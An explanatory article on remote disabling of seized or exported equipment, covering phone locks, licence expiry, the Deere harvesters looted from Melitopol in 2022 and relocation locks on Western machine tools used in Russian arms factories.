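# Remote disabling of seized or exported equipment in wartime and trade disputes

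## How equipment is disabled from a distance

Remote disabling means stopping or limiting a machine from a distance after it has left the hands of its maker or the government that allowed its sale. It became practical on a large scale when manufacturers put software and network connections into ordinary goods. A phone, tractor or machine tool may now depend on a server its maker runs, updates only the maker can issue, or a permission the maker can decline to renew. Most owners notice this link only when it helps them, for instance by locking a stolen phone. Governments and manufacturers also have an interest in disabling equipment looted by soldiers, such as the farm machines taken from the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol in 2022, and exported equipment, which can end up serving a government that the exporting country regards as an adversary.

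The controller is the maker, seller, service operator or government able to disable or limit the equipment. The holder is whoever physically has it, lawfully or not. A kill switch is a built-in feature that lets someone other than the holder stop a device from working. People also use the term more loosely for almost any dependence on a foreign supplier. This causes confusion because there are at least four ways to cut a holder off, and a holder who can defeat one may be helpless against another.

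### Four routes

A **remote lock** is a command that stops a device from running. The owner of a stolen iPhone, for example, can sign in to Apple's website on another device and mark the phone as lost. As Apple's *Use Lost Mode in Find Devices on iCloud.com* explains, the phone then needs its passcode, and Apple suspends the payment cards on it. To stop a thief from wiping the phone and selling it as new, Apple also keeps a record on its servers that ties the phone to the owner's account. Apple says nobody can erase or reactivate the phone without the account password or the device passcode. Companies can also lock phones in bulk. In the UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) on phone theft, Dion Price, chief executive of the phone-locking firm Trustonic, said his customers' phones ship "ready to lock". He said that if a lorry-load disappears, the customer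 sends over the serial numbers and Trustonic locks the phones within about 30 seconds, provided they have a Wi-Fi or mobile signal.

Some machines can lock without any command. A relocation lock stops a machine when it senses that someone has moved it, until the maker unlocks it. A geofence is a more general rule that allows, limits or blocks operation according to location. Either the device or the network that serves it can apply a geofence.

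**Service denial** leaves the device unchanged but withholds an outside service it needs. British mobile networks refuse to connect phones on a shared list of stolen ones, which they recognise by the IMEI, the serial number of the phone's modem. The phone still works on Wi-Fi, which is one reason *Mobile devices*, by the mobile operators' trade body GSMA, also supports locks on the device itself. The block works only on participating networks. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief digital officer, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the scheme covers about 10% of the world's operators, and that coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. Thieves have adjusted, and the London police estimate that 78% of stolen devices later connected to networks overseas, according to the BBC's *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. In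 October 2023 the police began asking Apple and Google to refuse stolen phones access to their cloud services, which, unlike mobile networks, are run by much the same companies in every country.

The British list is a blocklist, which names the devices to refuse and lets all others through. An allowlist is a register of approved devices. The operator refuses service to any device not on it, so it also blocks devices the operator has never heard of. However, every lawful user has to register, and some will not manage it in time.

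An operator can also disable a whole product line by shutting down the service it depends on. Natasha Tusikov (2019), in *Regulation through "bricking"*, gives the example of Revolv, a hub that linked the lights, motion sensors and garage doors in a house. Google's sister company Nest bought the business in 2014 and shut down the service in May 2016, after which the hubs were undamaged but no longer did anything useful.

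An **expiring licence** is a permission that runs out unless the controller renews it. Microsoft's subscription Office programs, for example, connect to the internet now and then to check that the subscription is still active. If they cannot do so for an extended period, usually around 30 days, they display a warning and eventually switch, without any command from Microsoft, to what the company calls reduced functionality mode. The user can then open and print documents but cannot edit them or create new ones.

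**Support withdrawal** is the slowest of the four. The controller stops providing the parts, repairs, updates and expert help that keep equipment from degrading. An old phone whose maker has stopped issuing updates, for example, still works, but less and less well and with unpatched security holes. Apple combines a form of support withdrawal with its locks by refusing to repair, replace or take in trade a device that still has its activation lock on, according to its *Written Evidence* (2025) to the same parliamentary committee. The effect depends almost entirely on the machine. One that needs a factory engineer every few weeks will soon develop problems, while a simple pump might keep working throughout the dispute.

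### What a remote lock needs

For a remote lock to work, the controller must identify the unit, reach it, and have it obey.

Identifying the device to disable is often difficult. Victims of phone theft do not always know their IMEI, and some phones have several modems, each with its own number. Price told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that his system has to capture a phone when someone first turns it on, so it cannot cover phones already in use. A heavy machinery maker with good dealer records can probably identify its products more easily, at least until they are resold.

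Thieves concentrate on keeping the disabling signal from reaching the device. London's phone gangs wrap stolen phones in foil or put them in Faraday bags, which block radio signals, very soon after the theft. According to Apple, if a phone is offline when its owner marks it as lost, the owner's message will not appear on the screen until the phone next connects. The eventual buyer wants to go online, however, which favours the controller. About three quarters of the exported phones that police were able to analyse had reconnected abroad. A lathe or a tractor can be used without a connection, so a holder who knows about the lock may be able to leave the antenna unplugged permanently.

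A remote lock keeps working only if the maker's engineers can block other people's attempts to bypass it. In June 2026, 9to5Mac reported that Apple had used data from a new partnership with the London police to block illicit software that thieves had for resetting locked iPhones to factory condition. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, from the same month, says that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not come back into use, but does not give the number. Thefts and robberies involving phones fell by 18% in the year to May 2026. It is hard to credit much of that fall to the lock, because the commissioner's evidence that the fix was working concerned phones stolen "in recent weeks", so most of the year had probably passed before then, and the police were making many arrests throughout. The same problem affects the four-year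 low announced in the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), which came with more than 700 arrests in a month.

In a hypothetical case, a maker wants to stop 1,000 seized machines. It can identify 90% of them and reach half of those, and 95% of the machines it reaches shut down on command. Under these three conditions combined, it stops about 428 machines.

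1,000 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.95 = 427.5

So about 428 machines stop and 572 keep running, although two of the three rates are high. Better locks would add little, since perfect obedience would raise the number stopped only to 450. Raising reach from 50% to 90% would raise it to about 770. The example also favours the maker, because it assumes that each machine's chance of being reached is independent of the others. A single organised holder that sees the first few machines lock can order the rest offline, and reach then falls from 50% towards zero.

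A disabled machine still has some value. Apple concedes that thieves will most likely strip a locked phone for parts, and that the parts can sometimes be worth more than the phone. In 2024 it announced that it would extend the activation lock to spare parts. Individual parts that need pairing still work in another iPhone of the same model, though with some features impaired.

### When losing contact stops the machine

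Equipment with an expiring licence stops working unless the licence is renewed, so no signal has to reach it to shut it down. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building such licences into AI chips, because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and disconnected from the internet. The chip would run only if it had recently received permission. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down.

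Suppose the same 1,000 machines had such licences, and the maker stopped renewing them for the 900 machines it has identified. Unplugging the antenna would no longer protect those machines, and if 95% of them shut down when their licences expire, 855 would stop. Some of the 100 unidentified machines would stop too, because they are out of contact and can't receive the renewals the maker would have granted by mistake.

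This scheme has drawbacks for the controller. The machines keep running until their current permission expires, which may be weeks. The scheme also depends very heavily on the machines stopping at that point, so a holder will try to tamper with whatever enforces the expiry, such as the clock, the stored permission or the program that checks it.

The harm to lawful users is more serious. An offline device cannot detect whether it has been stolen or its paying owner is somewhere without a signal. Microsoft's remedy for Office is a licence that lasts 180 days offline, meant for secure sites, remote locations and field trips, but Microsoft does not offer it to all customers, and users who stay offline have to install security updates by hand. The licence spares a researcher in the field, but it also gives whoever steals the laptop up to half a year of use. Petrie suggests licences that last for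 days, long enough to restore contact by another channel, with satellite links or the physical transport of storage devices as a fallback. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a work on checking compliance with AI treaties, also discusses how a physical drive can carry a new licence to a current chip that never connects to the internet. That works in a data centre with a courier, but it is much less help to a farmer or a medical unit near a front line, who may lose contact because of the same war that made the controller want the licences.

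The controller can also lose the signing keys. Petrie lists their destruction among the possible attacks. If someone erased every copy, all the chips would permanently stop working, including those held by authorized users.

### What changes when the holder is a state

A phone thief has to sell quickly, avoid the police and use tools that are on the market. A state-backed holder, meaning one that can draw on a state's engineers, money, territory and legal protection, has few of these constraints. It can store machines until someone finds a workaround, which is any way to restore use, whether by defeating the control or by replacing what the controller withheld. If it has several hundred units, it can ruin a dozen by taking them apart and still have most of them left.

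*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts the likely attackers of chip-based controls into tiers. Commercial users mostly look for flaws in the software. Well-funded private groups can also carry out some physical attacks, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power consumption. States have semiconductor laboratories that can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits. But Ansari argues that doing this to thousands of chips, one at a time, is economically implausible even for a very capable state.

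Physically altering chips one at a time to defeat a remote lock is impractical at scale, but whether the same is true of other equipment depends on what a laboratory finds when it examines the first units. If it ruins a dozen units but discovers a software flaw, or a key that all the units share, the workaround can be copied to the rest for almost nothing. If every unit has its own secret key, the work must be repeated for each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates licences added to current AI chips through firmware, the low-level software inside the device, as "very unlikely to be secure against state actors". A state that wants only ten working machines for one factory can also pay for manual work that would be impractical for ten thousand chips.

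Makers' legal power over ordinary buyers rests on licence agreements, which Tusikov shows are one-sided. Nest, for example, told customers who did not want an automatic update that their remedy was to stop using the product. A foreign maker has little prospect of enforcing such terms against a holder whose own government wants the lock broken. By contrast, Scates described the authorities in Algeria, an export market for stolen phones, as very co-operative in tracing them. In Petrie's most demanding scenario, a state has the chips and tries to unlock them "overtly", with no need for secrecy.

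Ansari proposes settling for tamper evidence against state attackers, so that an attack on a chip leaves traces for inspectors to find, as in nuclear safeguards. That could suit a treaty, but in a war there are no inspectors to look for the traces.

Finally, a state can replace the equipment by buying from another country, smuggling, or funding its own industry. This may take many years, but each use of a control gives other buyers a reason to look for replacements too. Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls backfire by speeding up the rival's own innovation. Ansari considers the main objection to remotely disabling AI chips to be political, because many states will not accept a single point of leverage over them.

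People who seize equipment have varying degrees of state support. A soldier who steals a harvester to sell it does not gain a national laboratory's help just by taking it.

### Reported, demonstrated and used

Claims about kill switches vary widely in strength. A capability is reported if someone, such as an official, an unnamed source or the company selling it, says it exists. It is demonstrated if someone has made it work on real equipment under conditions that others could check. It is used if a controller has employed it against the equipment's holder in an actual dispute.

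The parliamentary record's account of Price's 30-second lock comes from Price himself, who sells it. His account is plausible, since he said that more than 70 companies pay for the service. The activation lock on iPhones is used against thieves who are highly motivated to defeat it, and for a time some of them did. In April 2026, off-switches embedded in AI chips were less proven than either lock. Ansari placed them in a category for ideas that are technically plausible but lack a working prototype.

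A remote shutdown is not proof of success, because the holder may have the machine running again a week later. A controller that never disables a machine was not necessarily bluffing. It may hold back because the holder would learn from the first shutdown what to repair, and other customers would learn that their own machines can be disabled. Public accounts of an incident often come from only one side, because makers have little reason to publicise locks that failed and holders have little reason to publicise machines that stopped.

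## Farm machines looted from Melitopol in 2022

Russian forces occupied Melitopol, a city in one of Ukraine's main wheat regions, in early March 2022. Over the following weeks, soldiers emptied the local branch of Agrotek, a dealer in tractors and harvesters made by the American company John Deere. Fylyppov and Lister reported in *Russians plunder $5M farm vehicles from Ukraine*, published by CNN on 1 May, that the soldiers first took two combine harvesters, a tractor and a seeder, and kept returning until they had taken 27 machines worth nearly $5 million. The harvesters were worth $300,000 each.

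At least one of the flatbed trucks seems to have belonged to the army, since it bore the white "Z" of the invasion force. Some of the machines went only as far as a nearby village. Others travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, in southern Russia, where their GPS showed them in the village of Zakhan-Yurt, near Grozny. According to CNN's contact, the thieves then found they could not even turn the harvesters on, because of a remote lock.

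The title of Hackaday's *For Once the Long Arm of John Deere Presses the Right Button* (2022) suggests that even critics of Deere enjoyed seeing the looted machines locked remotely. The New World's *The dangers of kill switches* says in its introduction that remote locking "thwarted the Russians in Ukraine", before turning to the technology's more harmful uses, but the evidence is too thin to state this so confidently.

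### One witness and a Facebook comment

CNN's account of the lock comes from one person, a Ukrainian businessman whom it left unnamed for his safety. He knew the details of the theft, but he was in Melitopol, and CNN does not explain how he learned what happened when the thieves tried to start the harvesters in Chechnya. He may have seen some of it in the machines' data, because Deere's tracking service can alert an owner when a machine moves or its engine starts.

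His claim is also narrower than CNN's opening lines, in which the thieves could not use any of the equipment. His quoted words concern only the harvesters, and CNN does not give their number or mention whether anyone locked the machines that stayed near Melitopol. A photo caption in *Ukrainian Ag Equipment Stolen by Russian Troops is Disabled Remotely* (Reichenberger, 2022) uses the more limited phrase "some of the equipment".

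Nobody has established who locked the harvesters. The contact said they "were locked remotely", without saying by whom. Farm Equipment (2022), an American trade magazine, and The Washington Times (2022) credited the dealership. *Russia has taken stolen harvesters from Melitopol to Chechnya*, from the Ukrainian news site Babel, credited "the owners", and Entrepreneur's *John Deere Remotely Disables Tractors Stolen in Ukraine by Russian Troops* credited the manufacturer. All of them were retelling CNN's report, so the number of outlets giving each version is not evidence for it. The Drive (2022) noticed the omission and asked Deere about the case, but had received no answer when it published. Reichenberger also asked the major manufacturers about the stolen equipment and had no reply by his deadline. Deere does not seem to have commented publicly on the lock since.

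The German broadcaster DW found that the dealer, Agrotek-Invest, had posted several times on Facebook about the theft of Deere harvesters and of machines made by Väderstad, a Swedish company known for its seeders. Väderstad commented under the posts that the machines had been remotely locked. This brief comment appears to be the only statement about the lock from a named company, and Väderstad would have known much more about its own machines than about Deere's harvesters. Still, it makes it likely that someone locked at least some of the stolen machines. The businessman is the only source for the claim that the thieves could not start the harvesters in Chechnya.

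### How Deere can track and stop a machine

A large modern Deere tractor or combine usually carries a modular telematics gateway. According to John Deere, this box contains a mobile modem and a SIM card, and connects to a GPS antenna and the machine's internal network. The engine and other parts have small computers, called control units, that exchange messages over that internal network. The gateway collects the machine's position and operating data and sends them over the mobile network to Deere's online service, where the owner can see them. If there is no signal, it can store up to 1,000 hours of data. John Deere's 2016 operator's manual, *JDLink Modular Telematics Gateway 4G LTE, Service ADVISOR Remote, and Ethernet Switch*, also covers a satellite module.

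A GPS receiver does not transmit, so a harvester's gateway must have connected to a network in or near Zakhan-Yurt for anyone in Ukraine to see it arrive there. The service could have continued across the border, because the contract that John Deere (2018) offered Ukrainian customers covered both Ukraine and Russia. A machine that can report its position can usually receive commands too, so the tracking is good evidence that a lock command could have reached these machines. It also suggests that the thieves did not expect a remote lock, since they had evidently not cut the connection before the journey.

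It is less clear what the command did once it arrived. *John Deere's digital security*, an article in the South African magazine Farmer's Weekly, describes the immobiliser fitted as standard to Deere tractors sold in the UK and Ireland. Any Deere key fits the ignition, but only the proper one starts the engine. In an immobiliser of this kind, a control unit must recognise the key before it lets the engine start. A remote lock could use the same system, with a message sent through the gateway making the control unit block the start whichever key is used.

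Dealers could already change a machine's software from their offices. John Deere's *Service ADVISOR Remote* describes how a dealer can use the mobile link to read and clear fault codes and push updates to the machine, but it does not list a remote start lock. The remote security features that Farmer's Weekly describes only alert the owner. They send a text message or email if the machine leaves a geofence set by the owner, and an alert if someone starts it during a night curfew. DW reported that someone had remotely activated anti-theft devices on the stolen machines, but did not identify the devices. The exact mechanism used on the harvesters therefore remains unknown. Some machines may simply have lacked the right key, although both CNN's contact and Väderstad spoke of remote locks.

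An engine lock would not have worked on every machine in the yard. Of the four that CNN itemises, the two harvesters and the tractor have engines, but the seeder, which a tractor pulls, does not. CNN does not break down the other 23, so between three and 26 machines had an engine to lock.

A machine without an engine may still depend on electronics. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), part of a settlement between Deere and the US Federal Trade Commission, lists certain planters and air seeders among the equipment whose software a repairer may need to reinstall. Väderstad could therefore have locked the controls of a seeder, but not a plough, which has nothing to lock. The thieves could still have towed the seeder, but they might not have been able to sow with it.

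Deere also offers a PIN lock for the cab display and satellite receiver, which thieves often steal without taking the machine. Locking them would have disabled satellite guidance but probably not stopped the machine. The 2016 manual classes displays as secondary devices, meaning the machine can do its main job without them.

### Who had the tools to unlock them

A farmer whose machine has an electronic fault may need special software to fix it. According to the FTC, Deere makes the only tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and for years it gave them only to authorised dealers. In their *Amended Complaint*, the FTC and five states accused the company of leaving farmers "wholly reliant" on those dealers for many key repairs. Campaigners for a "right to repair" want owners and independent mechanics to have the same tools. DW noted that many software makers defend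 such restrictions as protection against hackers.

This arrangement could have helped the looters, because they had captured a dealership. If a computer and a password in the Melitopol office were enough to release the lock, soldiers could have seized the computer and forced an employee to give up the password. However, Agrotek had eight branches, so its staff could perhaps have sent the lock from unoccupied Ukraine, and Deere could presumably have cancelled the captured branch's access. It matters who sent the lock because an occupying army can coerce a local dealer but not Deere's headquarters in Illinois.

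Russia also had Deere dealers. John Deere suspended shipments after the invasion, but says it declined to renew its Russian dealership contracts in November 2022, six months after CNN's report. In the spring of 2022, the looters could therefore have found people in Russia who knew these machines well and probably had Deere's repair software, though there is no evidence that a Russian dealer helped them. Unofficial software was also available. According to DW, some American farmers used pirated Ukrainian versions to get around the repair restrictions.

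Access to the tools has since widened in the United States, where the July 2026 settlement requires Deere to offer owners and independent repairers the same repair tools as its dealers, on fair and reasonable terms, for ten years. Deere admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to comply while the court considered the order. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* (2026), a law firm note, describes the settlement as effectively ending dealers' exclusive access to the full software. The required tools include the ability to disable and reset "any electronic lock, immobilizer, or security-related function" when a repair calls for it, and this item is not among those with later deadlines.

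Farmers had separately sued Deere as a group and negotiated a $99 million settlement. 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* described the settlement's repair provisions as much weaker than the FTC's. In August 2026, Western Ag Network's *John Deere $99 Million Right-to-Repair Settlement Moves Toward Approval* (2026) predicted that the court would approve the settlement some time after the new year.

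The FTC order keeps some protection against thieves. The tools check who is using them and whether that person may work on the particular machine, and Deere may require an independent repairer to have the owner's consent. But by the end of December 2026, Deere must also provide a way to reprogram machines offline. This helps a farmer with a broken combine and no phone signal, but makes it harder to check a machine against an up-to-date list of stolen ones. The order does not apply in Russia and came four years too late to affect the Melitopol machines. It does make such locks harder to rely on in a future war, because farmers benefit when many people can release a lock, and that also weakens it.

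### What the lock achieved

By the time CNN reported the theft, the machines were on a farm near Grozny. The contact said the thieves seemed to have found consultants in Russia who were trying to bypass the lock. He said the thieves would make some money even if they sold the harvesters for spare parts. No later report in Ukrainian or Russian seems to establish whether the consultants succeeded or where the machines went.

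The thieves could have made good money by selling the machines for parts. If the parts of a $300,000 harvester sold for a third of its price, which is a guess for illustration, the thieves would have made $100,000 from a machine that had cost them little more than the transport. Agrotek could see where its machines were but had no realistic way to get them back from Chechnya.

The lock did not deter the theft either. The soldiers kept returning for several weeks and apparently learned about the lock only after hauling the harvesters 700 miles. Later looters may have read the news and chosen other machines. Reichenberger cites a 2021 estimate of 130,000 tractors and 28,000 combines in Ukraine. Many of the tractors came from Belarus or from a factory in Kharkiv and had no modem, so nobody could disable them remotely.

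Other thefts received far less attention. *Farm machinery stolen by Russian troops remotely disabled* (2022), in the British magazine Farmers Weekly, describes a video of lorries carrying Deere tractors, a sprayer and combines made by the German company Claas, with a traffic police escort. The person who posted the video said the machines came from the Donetsk region, which would make this a separate theft from the one in Melitopol. The article does not mention whether anyone locked those machines.

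The looters had some of the advantages of a state-backed holder. They had what looked like military transport, and once in Chechnya they were beyond the reach of Ukrainian police and courts. But CNN's contact described rival groups of soldiers coming at different times, some in the morning and others in the evening, which sounds more like looting for profit than a government programme. There is no sign that Russia assigned engineers to the problem, and it had little reason to, because an army does not need combine harvesters to fight. Even a farmer who bought one in early May would not have needed it until the summer harvest, so the consultants had weeks to work before the delay caused anyone to lose a crop.

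The lock probably kept some opportunistic thieves from using or easily reselling a few expensive machines for a while. Nobody tested it against an army that urgently needed the equipment it had seized, so the common claim that Melitopol proved kill switches work in war is too strong.

The writer Cory Doctorow raised a different objection, that whoever controls the lock can use it against a machine's rightful owner as well as a thief. His episode on the story, *Podcasting "About Those Killswitched Ukrainian Tractors"* (Doctorow, 2022), is subtitled "Good spaceships don't have self-destruct buttons". Deere reportedly had 35% of Ukraine's tractor market in 2014. If a Russian hacker ever gained control of the company's locks, they could stop Ukrainian farmers' machines, potentially far more than 27 of them.

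## Western machine tools in Russian factories

Many of the machines that Russian missile factories use to cut metal are Western, and some makers fit them with a relocation lock, which disables a machine when someone moves it. The soldiers who took harvesters from Melitopol could still have sold a locked one for parts, but that would not help a factory that needs its machines to work.

A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and a milling machine moves a spinning cutter across the metal. With computer numerical control (CNC), a program guides these movements, so the machine can make the same complicated part repeatedly with very little variation. The Washington research group C4ADS (2024) lists precision-guided munitions and aircraft parts among the goods these machines help make. *From DMG Mori to Kalashnikov* (2025), by the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch, adds engines, guidance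 systems and ammunition, all of which a small error can ruin.

The machines also replaced skilled workers. Training an expert machinist used to take 10 to 15 years, while training a CNC operator takes about a year, according to *How Russia Imports Machinery for Arms Production and Can It Be Stopped* (2024), an investigation by the Russian outlet IStories. A plant that lost its CNC machines would therefore struggle to go back to manual ones. Russia built few CNC machines itself, and before the war it imported 70% to 90% of them, by StateWatch's figures.

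### A lock that senses movement

DMG MORI's *Export Control* describes the lock most clearly. DMG MORI, a German-Japanese company, is one of the world's largest makers of machine tools. It fits machines with a GPS-based device that detects when they have been moved. To activate a new machine, export control staff register the coordinates of its destination and the name of the employee who will go there. That employee takes a GPS reading on site and checks that it matches the registered coordinates. If the machine is moved without authorisation, it stays off. DMG MORI says the purpose is to stop third parties from using machines for military ends after an unauthorised sale or a bankruptcy.

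The lock can also inconvenience lawful owners. Techdirt's *Latest Twist On DRM Of Physical Products* describes someone who discovered that moving their milling machine at all would shut it down until the maker supplied a code. The maker was Mori Seiki, the Japanese half of today's DMG MORI. The machine had a gyro sensor as well as GPS, so it could presumably detect even a move across the workshop.

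Techdirt repeated an explanation that the US government wanted the lock to keep machines out of Iran. The Japanese rules are better documented. In March 2014 Japan's trade ministry began requiring relocation detectors on controlled machine tools sold into dealers' stock in certain regions, reportedly because buyers kept breaking their written promises about where the machines would go. The requirement made such sales to China and India possible. CISTEC's *東南アジア向けストック販売に関する規制強化の見直しについて* (2015), a letter to the ministry from a Japanese export-control association, accepted that as reasonable but asked the ministry to exempt Taiwan and six South-East Asian countries. Companies had complained that the device made small lathes too expensive to compete. Makers without local service staff also had to send someone from Japan, because only certain people could enter the password.

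Six years later, the industry presented the lock as an answer to diversion. In a joint letter, *移設検知装置のインセンティブに関する要望* (2021), CISTEC and the machine tool builders' association (JMTBA) told the ministry that a machine whose detector has tripped cannot cut metal and so cannot be diverted to a dangerous use. They asked the ministry to stop counting such cases as broken promises, and offered photographs of the stopped machines as proof. The letter suggests that these locks do trip in ordinary trade. It is weaker evidence that diversion is impossible, since the makers were asking for lighter treatment and did not discuss a buyer who pays someone to remove the lock.

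It is also unclear how many machines have one. DMG MORI's undated description covers all its machines, but in August 2024 the company wrote that it was still "expanding the installation" of such devices (DMG MORI, 2024). Some of its older machines in Russia probably lack them.

### Machines that never had to move

StateWatch reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has identified nearly 1,400 Western machines at more than 160 Russian arms plants. DMG MORI made more of them than any other company, and Germany supplied about half. The count depends on what appears in videos and paperwork, so the true number is probably higher. In January 2026, according to ArmyInform's *DIU releases data on fifty foreign machine tools* (2026), the agency published details of 50 foreign machines, including Czech waterjet cutters at companies that develop naval and coastal radar.

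Some of the plants that use Western machine tools make Russia's best-known missiles. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian weapons manufacturer found to be using German machinery for missile production* (2025) reports German lathes from GDW and Weiler at Novator, which reportedly makes the nuclear-capable Burevestnik. Panov's *Down the loophole* (2026) reports that the Votkinsk plant, which builds Iskander missiles, relies mainly on foreign equipment, including machines from Italy's Danieli and the Czech company TOS Varnsdorf. Any ability the makers have to disable their machines remotely has not stopped Votkinsk from increasing its output, and Russia launched at least 794 Iskanders at Ukraine in the first eight months of 2026.

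StateWatch infers from the dates of videos, leasing contracts and state procurement records that more than 80% of the 1,400 machines (at least 1,120) probably arrived before the full-scale invasion of February 2022. A relocation lock would have had little effect on these machines. If they had locks, the maker's staff had presumably released them at installation. The lock detects movement, so after that it would matter only if a plant moved or sold the machine.

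The EU had already banned supplying equipment to Russia's arms industry when DMG MORI opened a factory in the Russian city of Ulyanovsk in 2015. The factory's customers nevertheless included subsidiaries of the state arms group Rostec, the Russian investigative outlet Agentstvo reported in *Russian military-industrial complex continued receiving German machine tools* (2023). Its later investigation, *One of the world's largest machine tool manufacturers* (2024), used state procurement data to identify more than 30 defence companies among the pre-war buyers.

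After the invasion, Russian companies bought Western machines through intermediaries in Türkiye, China and South-East Asia, as VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported in 2026. Moiseienko's *How Banned Japanese CNC Machine Tools Secretly Flow Into Russia's War Machine* reports that sellers sometimes disguised product names in contracts.

Another route avoids Western machine builders almost entirely. StateWatch reported in 2026 that German and Japanese companies sell electronic control systems to Chinese factories, which build them into machines that they sell as Chinese. The Insider's *German firm Priminer supplied CNC machines to Russian arms manufacturers despite sanctions* (2026), citing the German newspaper Die Zeit, describes a German-Chinese manufacturer whose machines for Russia often had Siemens controls. DMG MORI's lock does not cover such machines. The Chinese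 factory would have to fit its own lock, and it has little reason to.

### What DMG MORI said it could do

DMG MORI announced its withdrawal from Russia in March 2022. According to Agentstvo, the company told the Financial Times in the spring of 2023 that it was developing a system to track its machines and disable them remotely if someone began using them to make weapons. This implies that it did not yet have one. Such a system would also be much harder to build than a relocation lock, which only has to sense movement, because the machine or its maker would have to distinguish a missile part from a pump part.

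In September 2023, Ukraine's anti-corruption agency (NACP) put DMG MORI on a public list of war sponsors in *German machines that produce weapons for the Russian Federation* (2023). Nine days later, in *Activities in Russia* (2023), DMG MORI rejected the accusation that it had broken its promise to leave. The company said it had cut every IT link from outside into Russia "to make it impossible to continue local operations". This was service denial, apparently aimed at its own Russian subsidiaries, and the company did not claim to have stopped customers' machines. If any of those machines were connected to the company over the same links, cutting them would also have removed the route for locking the machines remotely.

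DMG MORI's Russian subsidiaries kept operating, at least in part, after the invasion. A source close to the Russian management told Agentstvo that the factory then began assembling at least 200 machines from parts it already had. In a Russian court case over a customs fine, the factory's representatives said it was importing components to produce metal-cutting equipment under a contract signed in June 2022. DMG MORI's internal investigation in autumn 2023 found that employees in Russia had sold 122 Russian-built machines without management's knowledge. The company identified three buyers, all civilian.

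DMG MORI has not said whether those 122 machines had relocation locks. A lock that only company staff can release offers less protection when company staff are selling the machines, and a lock controlled by a dealer is similarly weaker once soldiers hold the dealership.

In February 2024 Vladimir Putin took control of the Ulyanovsk factory from DMG MORI and placed it under state management. Russian media reported its first new CNC machine by that September. In 2025 the factory exhibited copies of two DMG MORI models as its own, according to Russian media reports cited by StateWatch. Under state management, the factory can build machines without the lock.

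No maker appears to have said publicly that it stopped a particular machine tool in Russia. DMG MORI mentioned no such case in its August 2024 statement, which discussed both the relocation devices and the lost factory. No published court file or leaked document seems to describe a machine that locked in a Russian arms plant and later came back into use. Some machines may have done so without public notice. A maker that announced that a lock had worked in such a plant would be admitting that its machine had got there, and a plant with a smuggled machine is unlikely to complain in public.

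### The trade in workarounds

Most of what is known about bypassing these locks comes from people who sell the service. IStories found from customs data that Russia imported at least 6.4 billion roubles' worth (about $70 million) of CNC machines and components in 2023. One of its journalists posed as a customer and contacted a Russian dealer whose clients included a tank manufacturer. An employee said the dealer turned down orders if a machine's location tracking would show the maker that it was going to Russia, because the dealer would not be able to activate the machine.

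The dealer admitted that it could not deliver some machines, even though it had every reason to promise the customer whatever he wanted. This is probably the best evidence that the controls have any effect on the Russian trade.

However, the same employee said that the dealer's richest clients had found specialists able to disable the trackers. The journalist then found a company that promised to do it for 500,000 to 1 million roubles (about $5,600 to $11,200 at the time). Neither the employee nor the company seems to have named a machine or said how long the work took. Disabling a tracker before a machine is moved may also differ from reviving a machine that has already locked. One interested party says the workaround has succeeded, but nobody has demonstrated it in public.

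The factories had less trouble with software that had no live connection to its maker. A Russian supplier told the journalist that Siemens could not switch off its product-design software in many defence plants because the copies there run on closed systems. The supplier still offered licences with no expiry date. The software no longer receives updates, but he expected it to work for another 10 to 15 years. A dealer admitted supplying pirated copies of another company's software after the sanctions interrupted the delivery of licence keys.

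### Why a factory pays

A factory has more reason than a looter to persist in unlocking a machine. A looter wants a quick sale, whereas a factory with state orders has to deliver weapons for years and loses output every week that a machine is idle. Many plants also own similar machines, so specialists get enough repeat business to make learning to unlock them worthwhile. Cost alone does not explain the difference, since the higher of the two advertised unlocking fees is less than 4% of the price of one of the Melitopol harvesters, although unlocking a harvester is a different job.

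*Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026) describes a Russian company, Galika-Service, that maintains Western machine tools. A leaked internal document lists maintenance contracts, active from 2024 to late 2025, with 87 Russian companies, 51 of them in the defence sector. The contracts were worth nearly $3 million in total. The Kalashnikov Concern, which makes guided missiles and drones as well as rifles, accounted for nearly $800,000, and the Imperial Tula Arms Factory for $500,000. At the advertised prices, Kalashnikov's share would have covered disabling the trackers on roughly 70 to 140 machines.

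The people doing this work had often learned it from Western firms. Galika-Service is the Russian arm of a Swiss firm that spent years exporting these machines to Russia. Agentstvo similarly found that Service Pro, a certified partner of DMG MORI, maintained and repaired machines at missile and air-defence companies in 2022. A state-backed holder may therefore not need a national laboratory to keep its equipment running, because it can hire the maker's former partners.

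Withdrawing support has at least had a visible effect. DMG MORI said in September 2023 that it had supplied no machines or components to Russia since the invasion, and Kalashnikov reported trouble with supplies and servicing in 2022. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, told Yurchenko that Brussels should target the consumables that keep the imported machines running. Factories have to keep buying these because they wear out even in a machine that is never relocated.

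EU sanctions leave a large gap because they require a parent company to make only its "best efforts" to stop subsidiaries outside the EU from undermining them. Panov's investigation identified 27 European companies whose subsidiaries still supply Russia's arms industry, with goods ranging from specialty lubricants to complete machine tools.

Kalashnikov has also tried to replace the imports with its own machine tools. It aimed to build 100 in 2022 and 160 in 2023, and expected to double its output in 2024. Roman Steblivskyi of the Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a think tank, told Yurchenko that Russia still cannot make enough advanced machines of sufficient quality. Kalashnikov's spending fits that view, since it was Galika-Service's largest customer after two years of expanding its own production.

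## Airliners and fighter jets cut off from their suppliers

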